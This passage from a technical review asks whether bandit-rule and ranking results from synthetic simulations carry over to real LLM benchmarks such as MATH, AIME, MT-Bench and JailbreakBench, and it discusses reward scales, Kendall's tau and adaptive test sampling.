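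The most aggressive version, which keeps one prompt per context, was competitive only on CommonsenseQA and fell well short on Summarization. So the failure built into the synthetic environments also appeared on a task that wasn't designed to produce it. Mahmud and colleagues attribute it to prompts that look good on single answers but gain little from more samples. Because the stored probabilities determine every arm's expected reward, anyone with the public data could easily check whether Summarization's best prompt at many samples ranks low at one.

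Choosing the prompt and the number of samples together beat choosing them separately by up to 25%, and beat optimizing the prompt alone by up to 50%. The 50% is less impressive because the prompt-only rules could not give extra samples to the users for whom samples were free. Both percentages also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 is a 25% gain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same rise would be from 0.60 to 0.625, a gain of about 4%.

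The tuning runs in the appendix give exact scores for three kinds of rule. The table uses the settings that Mahmud and colleagues chose, with a screen that keeps four prompts per context. Standard errors are at most 0.04 on Synth-Categorical and 0.01 elsewhere.

| Environment | Screening, 3,000 answers | UCB, 3,000 | Epsilon-greedy, 3,000 | Screening, 40,000 answers | UCB, 40,000 | Epsilon-greedy, 40,000 |
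|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth-Bernoulli | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| MATH | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Synth-Categorical | 2.77 | 2.83 | 2.72 | 2.88 | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Helpful-Harmless | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Summarization | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

With 40,000 answers, UCB beat the four-prompt screen on both synthetic environments and on Summarization, tied with it on Helpful-Harmless, and trailed it by 0.01 on MATH and CommonsenseQA. This seems to conflict with the paper's broader claim that PSST and screening significantly beat the standard rules in all six environments at nearly all budgets. But these results come from tuning runs that used only 20% of the data and left out full PSST, which may well have beaten UCB in the final comparison. So the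 claim could hold for full PSST but not for the screen. Mahmud and colleagues do say that UCB performed comparably in some environments above 20,000 answers.

Each synthetic environment has two recorded counterparts with the same aggregation rule, so the table shows whether synthetic results alone would have led to the right choice between UCB and the screen. With 3,000 answers, the screen did better on Synth-Bernoulli, and also on MATH and CommonsenseQA. With 40,000, UCB did better on Synth-Bernoulli but slightly worse on MATH and CommonsenseQA. On Synth-Categorical, UCB did better at both budgets. It did worse than the screen on Helpful-Harmless and Summarization with 3,000 answers, but with 40,000 it did better on Summarization and equally well on Helpful-Harmless.

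The winner carried over in three of these eight cases, failed to in four, and tied in one, which is no better than chance, but the loss from a wrong choice was never more than 0.03. The order of UCB and epsilon-greedy was more stable. With 40,000 answers, UCB was ahead in all six environments.

UCB outperformed the screen by 0.05 on Synth-Bernoulli but trailed it on both real voting tasks. On CommonsenseQA, every rule in the tuning tables scored between 0.74 and 0.77 at every setting and budget, so no rule could have outperformed the others by much.

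Settings carried over poorly as well. With 5,000 answers, UCB did best on Synth-Categorical with an exploration constant of 2. On Summarization, a constant of 2 scored 0.19, while 0.1, the lowest constant tried, scored 0.21. This is partly because Synth-Categorical's scores span a range four times as wide, so a constant of 2 there corresponds to about 0.5 on the recorded tasks. But 0.5 also did slightly worse than 0.1 on both tasks.

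### Biased coins and mathematics contests

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic environment to compare ways of ranking language models. They treated whole models as the options and asked how many repeated trials a ranking method needs to put them in the right order.

The simulation uses eleven imitation models built out of biased coins. Each model has 30 success probabilities, one per question, and the models' average probabilities range from 0.23 to 0.73. Two models have exactly the same average. In one trial, every model answers every question once. The simulation runs 1,000 sets of 80 trials and ranks the models after each trial.

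Models can be ranked by average accuracy or by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right. The paper's own method, Bayes@N, estimates each success probability as (r + 1)/(N + 2) after r right answers in N trials. Averaged over the questions, these estimates always put the models in the same order as average accuracy, but Bayes@N also provides a measure of uncertainty. The comparison of rankings is therefore between accuracy and Pass@k.

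Agreement with the true order is measured by Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.96. (Hariri and colleagues use a version that adjusts for ties. With one true tie, an estimated ranking without ties can reach at most 0.99.)

In the simulation, the ranking by accuracy started closer to the true order than the ranking by Pass@k and approached it faster. The same happened with real models on four 30-question contests: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). On all four, the ranking by accuracy exceeded a τ of 0.90 within ten trials.

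The full ranking took much longer to settle. With eleven real models, the ranking by accuracy settled after an average of 44.2 trials on HMMT and 27.1 on BrUMO. The best versions of Pass@k took 69.5 and 48.5 trials, respectively. On the 2025 AIME, neither method's ranking settled within 80 trials, and with 20 models the ranking did not settle on any of the four contests.

In the simulation, two of the coin models have averages of 0.608 and 0.6213, and 80 trials ranked them correctly only 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 trials, or 5,970 answers per model. Real models with equally close scores would be just as hard to rank, and a ranking with more models has more close pairs.

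The method that won in simulation also won on all four contests, and near ties were difficult there too. But the test on real models is weaker than the simulated one because nobody knows the models' true order. Hariri and colleagues used the accuracy ranking from all 80 trials as the reference, then resampled those same trials to see how soon a method reproduced it. If two models are equally good, their 80-trial averages will still differ by luck, and resampled sets of 80 trials will reproduce that accidental order about 75% of the time. A ranking can therefore be stable in this test partly because of luck in the original trials.

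The choice of reference also favours accuracy over Pass@k, which measures the chance of solving a question at least once in k attempts. Suppose model A always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B solves every question 45% of the time. A is more accurate, but B has the higher Pass@2 (0.70 to 0.50), and more trials would not change this. All the methods eventually agreed on the eleven coin models, but a researcher could easily choose probabilities for which they never would. Slow convergence on the real contests may therefore come both from noise, which the simulation represents, and from a real difference in what the two methods measure.

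*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 72 ranking methods and 20 real models on the same contests. It accepts that there is no universal reference for ranking methods. With all 80 trials, between 19 and 34 of the other methods gave exactly the same order as accuracy, depending on the contest, so the choice of method often made little difference.

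The choice of method mattered more with a single trial, and the best method changed. On three contests, the best method added each model's greedy answer (its answer at temperature 0) to that trial, and its average τ was between 0.78 and 0.86. On HMMT, the hardest contest, the greedy answer did not help, and plain accuracy was among 21 methods that tied for first place at 0.79. Since the best method can change from one mathematics contest to the next, we can't expect to find one by simulation that is best on all of them.

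The 2025 paper simulated a similar use of extra evidence, using results from an old version of a model to help rank the new one. The old results helped when there were few new trials but did harm when given too much weight. Each model's update in that simulation was a small random change, but greedy answers can differ systematically from sampled ones, in which case even a small weight may do harm.

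### Deciding which test prompt to repeat

The third study, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses bandit rules to reduce the effort of testing a single system. It estimates the number of test prompts on which the system behaves as desired with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.95. Each arm is one test prompt, and the reward for trying it is the resulting drop in uncertainty about the number of such prompts.

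After each answer, the method updates a probability distribution for that prompt's pass rate. If γ is the probability that the rate is below the threshold, the prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count of prompts below the threshold. With the prior used in these experiments, a prompt that passes all 20 tries still has about a 15% chance of a true rate below 0.95. A prompt that fails five of 20 tries needs no more, because its true rate is almost certainly below 0.95.

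Kher and colleagues compare three exploration rules. Round-robin tries every prompt in turn. The greedy rule tries the prompt with the largest expected drop in variance, calculated from the current average estimate of each pass rate. Thompson sampling does the same calculation but draws each pass rate at random from its distribution.

They simulated four scenarios, each with 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.95 and 1,000 runs.

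| True pass rates | Did adaptive rules beat round-robin? |
|---|---|
| All 100 almost exactly 1 | No |
| All 100 almost exactly 0 | No |
| 50 almost exactly 1, 50 at 0.75 | Yes, clearly |
| 95 almost exactly 1, 5 at 0.93 | Hardly |

The adaptive rules save effort by neglecting prompts whose status is already clear. If all the prompts look alike, there is nothing to neglect.

They then tested real systems from OpenAI on four benchmarks. For MT-Bench, a judge model compared two systems' answers to general requests, and a pass meant the judge preferred the first system's answer. JailbreakBench measured whether systems refused harmful requests, ALFWorld whether they completed simulated household tasks, and GAIA whether they correctly answered questions that require web searches. The saving in the table is how much less of the budget the greedy rule needed to match round-robin's final error. The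 last two columns show round-robin's error divided by the greedy rule's after an average of ten answers per prompt.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Threshold | Saving | Error ratio, Bayesian reference | Error ratio, observed pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 0.75 | 48% | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 0.95 | 0% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| ALFWorld | 15 | 0.9 | 47% | 3.01 | 1.02 |
| GAIA | 27 | 0.9 | 40% | 3.40 | 1.11 |

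The lack of any saving on JailbreakBench is the best example of a failure carrying over. Observed refusal rates exceeded 0.95 on 95 of its 100 prompts, the same split as in the fourth scenario. Kher and colleagues also show that the threshold was responsible. With thresholds of 0.8 or less, the greedy rule saved 54% to 84%, because a few refusals were enough to settle most prompts.

The order of the adaptive rules also carried over. Greedy was slightly faster than Thompson sampling in the third scenario and usually slightly faster on the benchmarks. After ten answers per prompt, greedy had a lower error than round-robin in 22 of 25 combinations of benchmark and threshold. In three of the 25, however, it never reached and held round-robin's final error.

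The last two columns show that the size of the gain depends on which reference is treated as correct. The Bayesian reference is the estimate the method itself would produce from all the stored answers. ALFWorld and GAIA have only 20 stored answers per prompt, so every rule must reach this reference once it has used them all. Greedy's advantage on these two benchmarks nearly disappears when the reference is the plain observed pass rates instead.

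The observed rates are also a poor reference. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.95 should count as above 0.9, but its observed rate exceeds 0.9 only if it passes at least 19 of 20 times, which happens 74% of the time. Neither column measures the distance from the truth, which can be measured only in the simulations.

The method also works with graded scores. For any cutoff, each grade either reaches it or doesn't, so counting the prompts whose grades usually reach it is the same problem as with right-or-wrong scores. With scores from a language-model judge, adaptive sampling matched round-robin's accuracy using 81–88% less of the budget.

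### Stored answers and shared designers

In each of the three studies, the same researchers designed both the synthetic and the real tests, and they made them alike. Mahmud and colleagues capped the number of samples at 32 in every environment and used the same cost weights for synthetic and recorded tasks. The coin models answer 30 questions in up to 80 trials, as the real models do. Matching the tests makes them easier to compare, but it leaves out the mismatches that someone with a different model, budget or cost structure would face.

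The "real" tests also draw on stored answers: 128 per prompt and question for Mahmud and colleagues, 80 per model and question for Hariri and colleagues, and 20 to 300 per prompt for Kher and colleagues. Random draws from a store are independent even if the model's live answers would not have been. The store never changes, whereas a supplier can replace a model halfway through a search. These studies therefore test whether invented probabilities can stand in for recorded ones, but not whether recorded ones can stand in for a live model.

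There are also few benchmarks to compare against. If a simulation had no bearing on reality, the rule that beat the other in simulation would still win on all four of four independent benchmarks one time in 16. Mahmud and colleagues' four recorded environments aren't even independent, since one language model produced all the answers and another wrote all the prompts.

A simulation is stronger evidence if the researcher runs it before seeing the benchmark result. The scenario with 95 easy prompts fits JailbreakBench very well, but anyone who had already seen the benchmark's results would have thought of testing that scenario.

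### What made the difference

The failures seen in simulation recurred on benchmarks that had the property that caused them. Screening did badly on Summarization, apparently because the prompts that were best with a single answer were not the best with many. It did no harm on CommonsenseQA, where the prompts and rules all scored about the same. Adaptive testing gained nothing on JailbreakBench while nearly every prompt needed the same amount of testing. Researchers can check for such a property with a small pilot. To check whether a screen is safe, for example, they can sample a few prompts 32 times on some questions and compare how the prompts rank with one sample and with all 32.

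The best-performing rule depended on the budget. *StraTune* (2026) tests bandit rules on a very small budget, using them to choose among three strategies for revising a language model's written instructions. Its rewards are categorical: 1 if a revision replaced the current instructions, 0.5 if it was saved for the final selection, and 0 otherwise. On LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, UCB tried the three strategies 6, 6 and 5 times and had the lowest score. In Mahmud and colleagues' tuning runs with 40,000 answers, however, UCB beat epsilon-greedy everywhere.

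The two studies also use different versions of UCB. Standard UCB1 has an exploration constant of √2. After 17 rounds, its bonus for a strategy with six tries is about 0.97, nearly the whole range of the reward, so UCB1 spreads its tries almost evenly. With Mahmud and colleagues' constant of 0.1, the bonus would be 0.07. A simulation would have revealed this problem in seconds if it used three arms and 17 rounds, but not if it used thousands of rounds.

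Research on recommender systems, which choose films or articles for users, found a similar dependence on data. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Scores on a fixed dataset correlated with the ratings simulated users gave once the recommender was running. But beyond a certain point, better scores brought little improvement in ratings, and the ranking of the recommenders changed with the amount of initial data. Both kinds of test were simulated, so the study doesn't show how well simulated results carry over to real systems. It still gives a reason to expect the size of a gain to carry over less well than its direction.

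A simulation can't test whether a method suits a task if the researcher wrote that match into it. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trained a bandit rule to choose among six ways for several models to work together, such as voting or debate. In a simulation where the best method for each task was known, the rule picked it 82% of the time and did better than always using any one method. This is evidence that the rule can learn which method suits which simulated task, but it doesn't show which method suits which real task. Chen and colleagues recommend voting for mathematics, based on earlier research. In their test on ten grade-school arithmetic problems, voting solved six, while debate and a method that plans before answering solved nine each. Ten problems are too few to show that voting is worse, but the result casts doubt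 on the recommendation.

Assumptions about the shape of the rewards can fail in the same way. Yano and colleagues assumed that rewards follow bell curves and predicted that best-of-N accuracy would rise and then fall. This did happen with real reward models, but probably less often than their assumption implied.
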